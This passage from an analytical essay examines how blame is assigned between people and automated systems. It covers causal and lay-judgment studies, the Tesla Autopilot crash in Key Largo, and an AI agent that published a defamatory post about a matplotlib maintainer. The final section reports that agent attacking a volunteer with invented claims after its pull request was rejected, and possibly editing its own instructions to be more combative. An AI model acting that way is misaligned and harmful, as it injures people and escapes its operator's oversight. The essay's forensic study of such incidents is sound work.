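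even though the aid is the more sensitive detector overall.

For the second measure, suppose a correct decision is worth 10 points, a false alarm costs 10 and a missed signal costs 20. With an 8 percent chance of a signal, saying "no signal" is worth 7.6 points on average and saying "signal" is worth −8.4. The measure is

reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action − value of the best action)

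The person chose the best action, so the reasonableness is 1 (100 percent) despite the bad outcome. This measure prevents an investigator from treating every bad outcome as the result of a bad decision.

The score for the other action is less meaningful because it depends on the scale of the points. It is e^(−16), or practically zero, but dividing all the points by ten would raise it to e^(−1.6), or about 20 percent, without changing the person's preferences. Before judging the decision, the analyst also has to supply the points, which means deciding what the person should have cared about.

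### Influence without intent

A person can easily raise their share without making a real contribution. Suppose someone follows the aid but decides every fifth case by flipping a coin. Half the flips match the aid's recommendation, so the person agrees with the aid in 90 percent of cases and their share is 0.47. A careful inspector who overrules the aid equally often because they have spotted its mistakes gets the same share.

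The formula measures how unpredictable a person's decisions are given the aid's advice. Someone who always does the opposite of what the aid recommends therefore has a share of zero, as does someone who always follows it.

A competent person can also score near zero without being influenced by the aid. Suppose an expert never sees the aid's advice, each is right 99 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no. They agree in about 98 percent of cases, so the expert's share is only 0.14. If they made the same errors, it would be zero. Douer and Meyer call their measure the person's "unique" contribution, and in that sense the result is correct, since the aid would have produced nearly the same answers. But the low score does not mean that the aid made the expert's decisions.

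An experiment could test whether the aid's advice influences the person's decisions or only matches them, by withholding the advice in randomly chosen cases. If the decisions stay the same, the person was not depending on the advice. Withholding it serves the same purpose as the known disturbance in the pilot experiments.

None of this shows what the person wanted. Two loan officers could each overrule the aid in 10 percent of cases and have a share of 0.47, even if one did so to correct its errors and the other to help friends. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to infer each officer's goal from the cases they overruled, which requires a model of the person, as in the robot-arm example.

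### What would have happened otherwise

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, start from a comparison between two ways of making a decision. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. An analyst can change one equation and calculate what would have happened. If a is the policy in use, a′ is the alternative and φ = 1 means that the bad outcome occurs, the blameworthiness of a is

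δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(φ = 1 | a) − P(φ = 1 | a′)}

This is the increase in risk from choosing a over a′, or zero if there is none. A further factor can reduce it if a saves time or money.

One of Qi and colleagues' two case studies concerns pneumonia. An AI system reads chest X-rays, decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a doctor. They compare this with a doctor who reads every X-ray. Neural networks play both roles in the simulation, with the stronger one as the doctor. Adding the AI lowered the F1 score, a measure of diagnostic accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.896 to 0.831. Qi and colleagues treat this drop as the blameworthiness of introducing the system, although strictly it is not a difference in the probability of an error.

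They then sort the individual errors by asking whether the doctor alone would have made them too.

| What happened | Errors | Who answers for them |
|---|---|---|
| The AI passed the scan on, and the doctor got it wrong | 2 | The doctor |
| The AI decided alone, but the doctor would also have been wrong | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing on scans |
| The AI decided alone, and the doctor would have been right | 73 | The AI and whoever designed that rule |

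The doctor is responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. Responsibility for the 83 errors in the middle row is the most debatable, because passing those scans to the doctor would not have changed the result. Qi and colleagues assign these errors to the AI and the designer because they think an AI ought to consider, among other things, that asking a human might help. This seems defensible, since nobody could have known at the time that the doctor would also be wrong. But the assignment then depends on how an AI ought to act as well as on what would have happened otherwise.

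The simulation also leaves out an important kind of error, in which a real doctor could have read a scan correctly alone but defers to the AI's wrong opinion when the AI passes the scan on. Under the framework's definitions, this error was avoidable, so the AI and the designer would be responsible for it and the doctor would not. The simulation doesn't test whether that is fair, because the network that simulates the doctor reads a scan the same way whether or not the AI has seen it first.

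Qi and colleagues reject an older approach based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join. They object that a party that does more of the work tends to receive more of the blame. Suppose an AI reads 950 scans and gets 2 percent wrong, while a doctor reads 50 and gets 10 percent wrong. The AI makes 19 errors and the doctor makes 5. Dividing the errors this way gives the AI 79 percent of the blame, even though its error rate is one-fifth of the doctor's.

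They also object that Shapley-style blame depends on the actual probabilities of harm, not on what each party should have known. If a misdiagnosis requires both a faulty AI and a doctor who approves its answer, each gets half the blame, even if the AI's developer had hidden the fault from the doctor. Qi and colleagues don't test these objections experimentally, and the critique they cite for the first is about using Shapley values to explain machine-learning models, not to assign blame.

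### How lay people assign causality

Ordinary judgment is an alternative to formal measures, for instance when a jury divides fault for an accident. Carro and Lagnado, whose bank-hacking stories showed how blame shifts when the AI chooses the means, had run five online studies by March 2026. Each study had between 50 and about 160 participants from Britain and the United States. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

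The stories cover misuse, in which the user wants the crime, and misalignment, in which the AI commits a crime that the user didn't ask for. In some, the AI gives the instruction and a person does the hacking.

| Story | Person's causality | AI's causality |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack banks | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
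| AI orders a person to hack banks | 83 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 92 | 25 |

In the first story, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user (24) and without the AI (22). A measure based only on what would have happened otherwise would treat the two alike, but participants rated the user as clearly more of a cause. The causal ratings add up to 144, so participants were not dividing a fixed total the way the formal shares do.

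People judged humans more harshly than AI for the same act. The hacker's blame rose from 74 to 94 when the person, rather than the AI, chose to hack. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, however, reports three studies of driving, medical and military decisions, with 628 participants, in which blame depended on which party had broken a norm, regardless of whether that party was human or machine. The results may differ because the first story was about bank hacking, a deliberate crime that people may find easier to attribute to a human.

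Carro and Lagnado also tested what happens when a story names more parties. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. In another version, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The causality rating of a user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing.

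In Qi and colleagues' framework, relabeling the AI's parts would not change how much the user's request raised the risk. It would change a Shapley share, because each party gets a half when two are necessary for the harm and a third when three are. On this point, lay judgment resembles the Shapley method, which Qi and colleagues reject. However, the lay judgments being compared came from separate groups of participants.

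People may also assign responsibility to someone who had no influence. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, who judged the occupant of a car that had injured a pedestrian. The occupant was the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them could control the car, so each would have a ResQu share of zero. Participants still held the occupants of the driverless cars more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi.

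## A fatal crash with driver assistance switched on

Unlike the occupants of those driverless cars, George McGee could steer and brake his Tesla Model S. On the night of April 25, 2019, it ran through a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

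McGee had switched on Autopilot. Its cruise control keeps the car at a distance from the one ahead, and its Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes Autopilot as Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road and respond to hazards the whole time. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided what a jury would hear in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which lists the facts that both sides accepted and the ones they disputed.

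Autopilot's cruise control has a 45 mph limit on roads like this one. McGee pressed the accelerator and went 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. Two of the times below come from the car's log, and the other two are estimates based on a steady speed of 62 mph, or about 28 meters per second.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 66 s (log) | The display warned that cruise control would not brake |
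| About 11 s (estimate) | The intersection was in clear view, 1,000 feet ahead |
| Between 3 and 4 s (estimate) | The software registered a stop sign 61 meters ahead |
| 1.65 s (log) | Autopilot aborted with a visual alert and no stated cause |

The software also detected the Tahoe, a pedestrian and the end of the road. The car didn't sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes.

### Who commanded the speed and the steering

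Both sides agreed that McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way down and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level, so the car kept steering while he controlled the speed. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also switched off automatic braking. The pedal record alone isn't enough to determine that, because it also depends on what the software does when a driver presses the pedal that far.

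In a more recent case, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* that the driver said the car was on Autopilot and that the family sued both Tesla and the driver. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. This shows that the driver was in command, but not whether the driver meant to accelerate or mistook the accelerator for the brake.

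The steering record in McGee's case is harder to interpret. Tesla said the car had detected his hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds. The sensor measures torque, and a driver can apply enough with one hand while feeling around on the floor with the other. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, argued that this was the defect, since a camera facing the driver would have detected that McGee wasn't watching the road.

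### Getting hold of the data

The Lion Air investigators had a flight recorder that kept the two command channels apart, but the plaintiffs in this case had to press Tesla for the car's data. According to another order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla told them it had no access to two of the car's computers because it understood that the Florida Highway Patrol had them. In March 2024 the plaintiffs complained to a magistrate judge that Tesla had not handed over all the log data or the augmented video, which shows what the software detected. The judge told Tesla to produce whatever existed. The two sides could not agree on how to put this in writing and were back in court in May.

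The plaintiffs' experts eventually used both the log and the augmented video. It is less clear how all of the data was found. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* credits an independent researcher with recovering crash data that Tesla had said did not exist. But the same sentence describes court sanctions that appear to belong to a different Florida case, so it is weak evidence for this claim. After the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the data-related evidence should not have been admitted and had prejudiced the jury.

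### What a recorder has to store

Some countries set minimum requirements for such records. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping in which the system drives and the driver takes over when asked. The car must record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating. It must also record emergency maneuvers, collisions and serious failures. Each entry includes the date, the time and, where relevant, the reason.

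The regulation would not have covered McGee's car, even outside the United States, because a driver using a Level 2 system never hands over the driving. A newer rule, UN Regulation No. 171, covers this kind of assistance and requires the system to monitor whether the driver has disengaged, including visually.

A log of the Regulation 157 type would have helped investigators of the Key Largo crash if it included times. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 meters from the Tahoe. A recorder that stored only the state at impact would have shown Autopilot as off, and an investigator might have concluded that McGee had been driving unassisted. Even a full list of switches and overrides would leave out what the software had detected, where the driver was looking, and what the driver expected the car to do.

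### What McGee expected

McGee's testimony about what he expected from Autopilot seems contradictory at first. He said he knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he was responsible for driving safely, and that the car would not stop for stop signs. But he also said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

These statements are compatible, because the first group is mostly about whose job it was to avoid a crash and the second is about what the car would do if McGee failed. Bloom compared McGee to a ship's captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but thinks the first mate can take over. Tesla had argued that it owed McGee no warning because he already knew he was responsible. Bloom replied that knowing this did not show McGee understood that the car might fail to brake.

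McGee's testimony that he expected the car to stop calls for some caution, because he gave it later, when it could shift some of the blame to Tesla. In the 911 call just after the crash, he said that he had dropped his phone and wasn't looking, and he told police that he had been using cruise control. The quoted remarks from that night don't mention expecting the car to stop. He may well have believed all along that it would, but his statements from that night are better evidence of what he did than of what he believed.

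The warnings conflicted with the marketing. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, and that above 50 mph cruise control might not brake for a stationary object partly in the lane. McGee had not read those warnings. The display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but Bloom considered this more an instruction than a warning, because it did not mention the danger of not doing so.

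Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in 2016 that the car would brake for anything dense, even an alien spaceship. There is no evidence that McGee saw or heard either statement, but he did say that he had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving Teslas without using their hands. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 percent, wrongly thought the car could drive itself.

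### Would he have looked down anyway?

To blame Autopilot's design for McGee's inattention, the plaintiffs needed a model of his behavior. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, built one from the car's log. McGee had used Autopilot for 84 to 91 percent of his driving time. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the system shuts off for the rest of the drive after repeated warnings about inattention. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again, which took 2.5 minutes on average. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

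Moore inferred that McGee badly wanted to keep using Autopilot. He argued that if a strikeout had suspended Autopilot for a week, McGee would either have paid more attention or have been driving without it that night, and in either case would probably have avoided the crash. Tesla objected that a week's suspension would also have changed the timing of all the later strikeouts, so nobody could tell whether a suspension would have been in force on the day of the crash. Bloom called that argument persuasive but let the jury hear Moore's opinion, because an expert doesn't need to be certain.

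This is an inference from behavior to preferences, like fitting a cost function to a driver's steering, and it has a similar weakness. At least three drivers would fit the record of that night:

- One trusts the car to stop for obstacles. A clear warning might have kept this driver's eyes on the road.
- Another knows that the car may not stop but takes the risk on a quiet road. A warning adds little here, though the threat of losing Autopilot for a week might work.
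- The last one reaches for a dropped phone in any car, and only automatic braking would have helped.

The strikeouts make it likely that McGee was often inattentive with Autopilot on. Bloom thought they also gave Moore a reasonable basis for concluding that McGee was more distracted with Autopilot than without it. They support that conclusion less strongly, because the system issues strikeouts only while it is running, so the log has no comparable count for the 9 to 16 percent of his driving he did without it. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, and Moore conceded that other drivers run the same stop sign without it.

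Bloom relied much less on psychology in assessing another alleged defect, that the car had detected obstacles and done nothing. She wrote that no additional evidence was needed to infer that a warning or automatic braking would probably have prevented the crash.

A rough calculation supports her on braking. When the software registered the stop sign, the Tahoe was about 100 meters away, based on the distances Tesla's expert used to recreate the scene. Hard braking from 62 mph takes about 50 meters on a dry road, so the car could have stopped itself in time whatever McGee was doing. A warning would have prevented the crash only if McGee reacted quickly enough. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, he would have traveled 42 meters before braking and stopped just short of the Tahoe. With three seconds, which Boeing assumed for its pilots, he would have hit it at nearly 50 mph.

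Whether the 2019 car should have been able to brake is a separate question. Tesla said that its systems were designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one, and Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. Under Florida law, however, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test uses a hypothetical buyer's expectations instead of McGee's, so it didn't matter here whether McGee had heard Musk's claims. The jury still needs a model of a person, but can base it on its own idea of what people expect.

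### What 33 percent means

Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation and let the jury decide the claims of defective design and failure to warn. In August 2025 the jury found McGee mostly to blame but Tesla also responsible (Fortune, 2025), and put Tesla's share at 33 percent.

Dividing responsibility in this way is called comparative fault, and the percentage determines how much of the compensation a defendant owes. The jury put the total harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's third was roughly $43 million. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, $19.5 million of this was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, rather than dividing them between Tesla and McGee. The news report *Benavides v. Tesla*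 gives the total as $242,570,000, so punitive damages make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes.

The verdict does not mean that Autopilot caused a third of the crash. If an attentive driver would have stopped in time, and a car with better automatic braking would have too, then correcting either McGee's behavior or the car alone would have prevented all of the harm. Both contributions were then necessary, and the physics of the crash provides no basis for dividing them 67 to 33. The entropy-based shares that researchers compute for decision aids don't provide one either, because they describe many decisions rather than a single crash.

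Under Florida law, Tesla's conduct had to be a substantial factor in the injury, but not the only cause or even the main one. The percentage assigned to each party reflects how badly that party failed in its duties, rather than its causal share. If McGee had read the manual and ignored it, a jury might reasonably have given him a larger percentage, even though the car would have followed the same path.

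### The case for holding the driver responsible

Before the trial, Tesla said that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and blamed a distracted driver, according to Fortune (2025). A lot of evidence supports this. McGee had accepted the job of supervising the car. He could have braked at any point, had about 11 seconds to see the intersection, and admitted that nothing had prevented him from stopping. The plaintiffs' side accepted that in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash.

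The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other industry groups in support of Tesla's appeal, disputes the plaintiffs' claim that the car should have had three additional features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019 and that no car on sale that year would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind might then hit it. The Chamber also argues that companies will add fewer safety features if juries punish them for adding one without adding every other.

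The point about false braking seems fair, and it makes the braking claim the hardest of the three to judge in hindsight. The point doesn't apply to blocking the system on unsuitable roads. General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable highways, and Tesla's own expert admitted that Tesla could have done the same. Tesla answers that Super Cruise needs stricter limits because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

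The Chamber also says McGee overrode every safety feature in the car. That goes beyond the facts the two sides had agreed on before trial, since Autosteer was still working and they disputed whether the emergency brakes were working. The Chamber calls the danger of distracted driving obvious, but Bloom had asked about the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla had spent years telling the public how good Autopilot was at avoiding collisions.

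Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

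### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

Elish's two original cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. On flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic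 and killed 228 people. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid too little attention to the role of automation, which had left them with little practice before they suddenly had to take control in a confusing emergency.

McGee only partly fits the description. The operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading panel and the Air France pilots had unreliable speed readings, but McGee would have seen the intersection if he had looked up. He had also chosen the speed and restarted Autopilot many times after it shut off for inattention.

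The resemblance lies in the role Tesla gave him. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its strong control of the car encouraged them to trust it. A driver in that role remains fully responsible for supervising a system that makes it easier to stop supervising. But NHTSA's finding is about drivers in general, so it can't show how much the design contributed to what McGee did that night.

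Tesla has successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. The victims there were riding in the Tesla, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. They never agreed to supervise the car or even to ride in it, so Tesla could hardly argue that they had accepted its risks. If the Eleventh Circuit decides that McGee was the sole legal cause, Tesla's share will fall from 33 percent to zero, even though the evidence about who was controlling the car will be the same.

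## An AI agent that published an attack on a programmer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh. Everyone in the Key Largo case knew who had been driving, but here nobody admitted to running the agent for six days. Anyone could see what the agent had done on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, but the operator's instructions were on a private computer. This was like having a film of the robot arm's hand without a record of the joystick.

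### The rejected contribution

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. Contributors propose changes to the project in pull requests, which maintainers accept or close. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes closing Rathbun's pull request as routine, because matplotlib requires that a human who understands the change be involved in any new code.

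The pull request offered a small speed improvement. According to the developer and blogger Willison (2026), it responded to a task labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had set the task aside for beginners and reports spending more time writing it up than the change would have taken.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words. The post used Shambaugh's past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice, and presented invented details as facts. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw across the internet took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

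Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers. OpenClaw sends the agent's instructions and recent history to a language model and carries out the actions the model selects. It can also start work on a schedule, without a new message from anyone.

### The operator's account

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh quotes, the operator describes the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

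The operator had told the agent to create scheduled reminders for nearly everything, including checking GitHub for mentions of itself, finding projects, submitting changes and responding to issues. It was also supposed to blog about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. Beyond that, the operator claims to have sent only replies of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

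The agent had been bringing decisions to the operator, and in that last reply the operator told it to stop. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, this changed the operator from an approver to an observer. Each such reply removed an occasion when the operator might have said what they wanted in a particular response.

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which would be an admission if taken literally. But the clauses before and after it are denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also treats the statement as a denial. The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the negative reactions. The operator did not explain why the agent kept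 running for six days after the attack.

### The personality file

An OpenClaw agent's configuration includes a text file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character. Rathbun's operator published its file, which opens by calling the agent important and "a scientific programming God". The file also includes instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out", support free speech, not stand down when the agent is right, and not let humans or AI intimidate it.

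But other lines in the file discourage this kind of attack. One includes the phrase "charm over cruelty", and the section headed "The Only Real Rule" begins with "Don't be an asshole", a rule the attack broke. Someone who had read the file beforehand might have expected a blunt and stubborn agent, but probably not an essay about a named volunteer's insecurity. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file looks. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

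Many lines in Rathbun's file are sharper versions of the default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md*. In the default, the agent is "becoming someone" and should "have opinions", to which Rathbun's file adds the word "strong". The default also advises care with anything public, such as emails and tweets, but Rathbun's file has no such line. If the version Rathbun started with in early 2026 included that advice, either the operator or the agent removed it.

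Either the operator or the agent could have edited the file, which ends by inviting the agent to update it. The agent is supposed to tell the user about any change, but the operator claims not to know when two of the most combative lines, on standing firm and on free speech, appeared or changed.

### Three explanations

Shambaugh gives personal odds for three explanations:

- 75 percent: the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval.
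- 20 percent: the operator told the agent to write it, or saw it happening and approved.
- 5 percent: there was no agent, and a person wrote the attack or had a chatbot write it.

The title of the incident in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) is more cautious and includes the word "Allegedly".

The odds don't come from a formal calculation, but Bayes' rule, which the robot arm's software used, helps sort the evidence. An observation favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. The evidence here bears on two separate questions, whether an agent was at work at all and whether the operator ordered the attack.

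| Evidence | Was an agent at work? | Did the operator order the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | Strong evidence that it was | No help |
| Two long posts in quick succession, with research and invented facts | Strong evidence that software wrote them | No help |
| A style full of lists and bold type, unlike the operator's | Moderate evidence that software wrote the posts | No help |
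| Different apostrophes in the operator's statement | Weak evidence of separate authors | No help |
| One attack, then an apology | No help | Weak evidence against |
| Six days of silence | No help | Fits either answer |
| The operator's denial | Weak evidence that it was | Very weak evidence against |

The activity data is the best evidence in the table. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals from Tuesday evening to Friday morning and had published the attack eight hours in. One person could not have kept that up by hand. Shambaugh took it as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but it mainly shows that an agent was running. Typing an order to a running agent takes a few seconds and leaves no gap in its activity. (Researchers have used the timing of posts in a different way to look for human prompting across a whole network of agents.)

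The writing style has a similar limitation as evidence. The attack reads like AI-generated text, while the operator's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. This suggests that an AI wrote the attack, but a person could still have ordered it. The style also doesn't rule out the third explanation, which includes someone using a chatbot. The operator's statement has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, so the operator probably wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in.

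On motive, Shambaugh argues that nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral, and that a troll would have attacked again instead of apologizing. These points are evidence against an operator who wanted attention, but weaker evidence against one who was annoyed about the rejection and might well have stopped after one post. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story went viral, which could suggest a financial motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists were probably behind it.

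Shambaugh uses the operator's silence as evidence on both sides of the question. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that no operator was paying attention. The operator also waited six days to come forward, which suggests that the attack was not an accident the operator regretted. Both inferences are weak. Careless and malicious operators would both have had reason to keep quiet while strangers were angry. The operator also admits to answering the agent's reports of criticism, and so was paying at least some attention.

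The operator's denial is very weak evidence. Suppose an operator who had not ordered the attack would always deny ordering it, and one who had would deny it nine times out of ten. The denial then multiplies the odds of innocence by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which would raise an investigator's probability of innocence from 50 percent to 53 percent. The agent's account is no better. In a comment on GitHub, it claimed that its operator's instruction not to waste effort on arguments came only after the incident, but the comment gives the operator and the agent the same name, and Shambaugh calls it confused.

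So the strong evidence mostly concerns whether there was an agent, and it justifies the low figure of 5 percent. The evidence for the 75 to 20 ratio between an agent acting alone and one under orders is much weaker. The ratio seems to depend largely on the expectation that people who use OpenClaw start an agent and leave it alone, because that is the attraction. That expectation is reasonable, but someone who was more suspicious of operators to begin with could accept the same evidence and end up near even odds.

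### Who wrote the combative lines

If the operator ordered the attack, or if there was no agent, then a person wanted Shambaugh attacked, and the attack served that person's goal. If the agent acted alone, nobody had asked for an attack, and whose goal it served depends on where the combative lines in the agent's file came from. Shambaugh divides the 75 percent into two possibilities without giving odds for each. The operator may have written the file more or less as published, or the agent may have gradually rewritten it. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of both.

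Some of the lines look human-written. "Your a scientific programming God!" and the line about the "1st ammendment" both contain mistakes that language models rarely make. The operator also had an incentive to play down their own part. But many lines resemble AI writing, and the default file encourages editing. The agent had also spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it may have picked up ideas.

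The apostrophes may offer another clue. In the copy of the file that Shambaugh published, the line beginning "Don't stand down" has curly apostrophes, while the rest are straight. If Shambaugh's reasoning about the operator's statement also applies here, someone may have pasted this line in from another program. The clue is weak, because some language models also produce curly apostrophes and the operator used several models, but it concerns the line that best fits what the agent did next.

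If the operator wrote that line, the operator wanted an agent that would resist when people rejected its work. The attack served that goal, though perhaps in a way the operator had not imagined, and the agent chose the means. If the agent wrote the line, the operator may have wanted only to fix bugs in scientific software. The aim of fighting back would then have come from the agent's edits and whatever text had influenced them, though the operator would still be causally responsible for letting an agent with public accounts rewrite its own instructions and for not checking the result.

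Lay people might not care about the difference. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories, it hardly mattered to participants whether the AI had chosen the aim once it had chosen the means. Shambaugh also thinks the exact scenario is unimportant to the public, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace in any case. That is fair from a target's point of view, but anyone trying to prevent the next attack needs to know which scenario occurred. Locking the file would stop an agent from making itself more combative, but it wouldn't stop an operator from writing a combative file from the start.

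Asking the agent would not help. In a post about its configuration, it wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The agent starts each session remembering only what its files contain, so it can't recall an edit that no file mentions.

An experiment could show how much the line "Don't stand down" mattered. An investigator would give many copies of the agent the same rejected pull request, include the line in the file for only half of them, and count the attacks in each group. If both groups attacked equally often, knowing who wrote the line would tell us little about whose goal the attack served. Varying the line is similar to applying the known disturbance in the pilot experiments. The investigator would first need to know which model was running that night and what else was in its instructions, and that information was on the operator's machine.

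### What the machine would have added

*No One to Blame* (2026) uses the case as an example of ambiguity built into AI systems. It argues that neither the operator nor outside observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack, and that everything happened too fast for humans to intervene. The speed explains why nobody stopped the publication, but not why the post stayed online for days. And some of the ambiguity existed only because outsiders had no access to the operator's computer.

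Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied what such a computer contains. They installed a version of OpenClaw from early February 2026, close to the time of the attack, on a Linux virtual machine. They performed one action at a time, such as setting up the agent or sending it a message, and copied the disk after each. Comparing successive copies showed which files each action had changed.

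Session transcripts were the most informative source. A transcript lists messages to the agent, its answers, and every use of a tool, with the exact input and result. It also records when someone switches the agent to a different model. Messages sent through the chat service Telegram include the time and the sender's name and account number. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so investigators may still be able to read it.

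Two other sets of records help show what triggered an action. One lists scheduled jobs and logs each run, so an investigator can find activity that no recent message prompted. The other lists sub-agents, which are temporary helpers that the main agent gives part of a task. This list matters because a sub-agent's transcript labels the main agent's request as coming from a "user", so an investigator could mistake it for an order from a person. By default, OpenClaw removes a sub-agent's entry from the list about an hour after its creation, though the sub-agent's transcript often survives.

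Transcripts could also help show who wrote SOUL.md, because they contain any text the agent added with its tools but not changes the operator made in an editor. Finding "Don't stand down" in one of the agent's edits would strongly suggest that the agent added it. If the transcripts were complete and the line wasn't in any of those edits, that would point to the operator.

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into four classes according to how they began. The right-hand column applies these to the attack.

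| Class | What the transcript might contain before the attack |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed | A message from the operator asking for a post against Shambaugh |
| Interpreted from an ambiguous instruction | A report from the agent about the closed pull request, and the reply "respond how you want" |
| Self-initiated | A scheduled check that finds the closed pull request, with no message from the operator about it |
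| Indeterminate | Missing hours, or no clear link between the post and anything before it |

The operator's account fits both the second and third rows. The operator says short, permissive replies were usual but doesn't say whether the agent received one that night.

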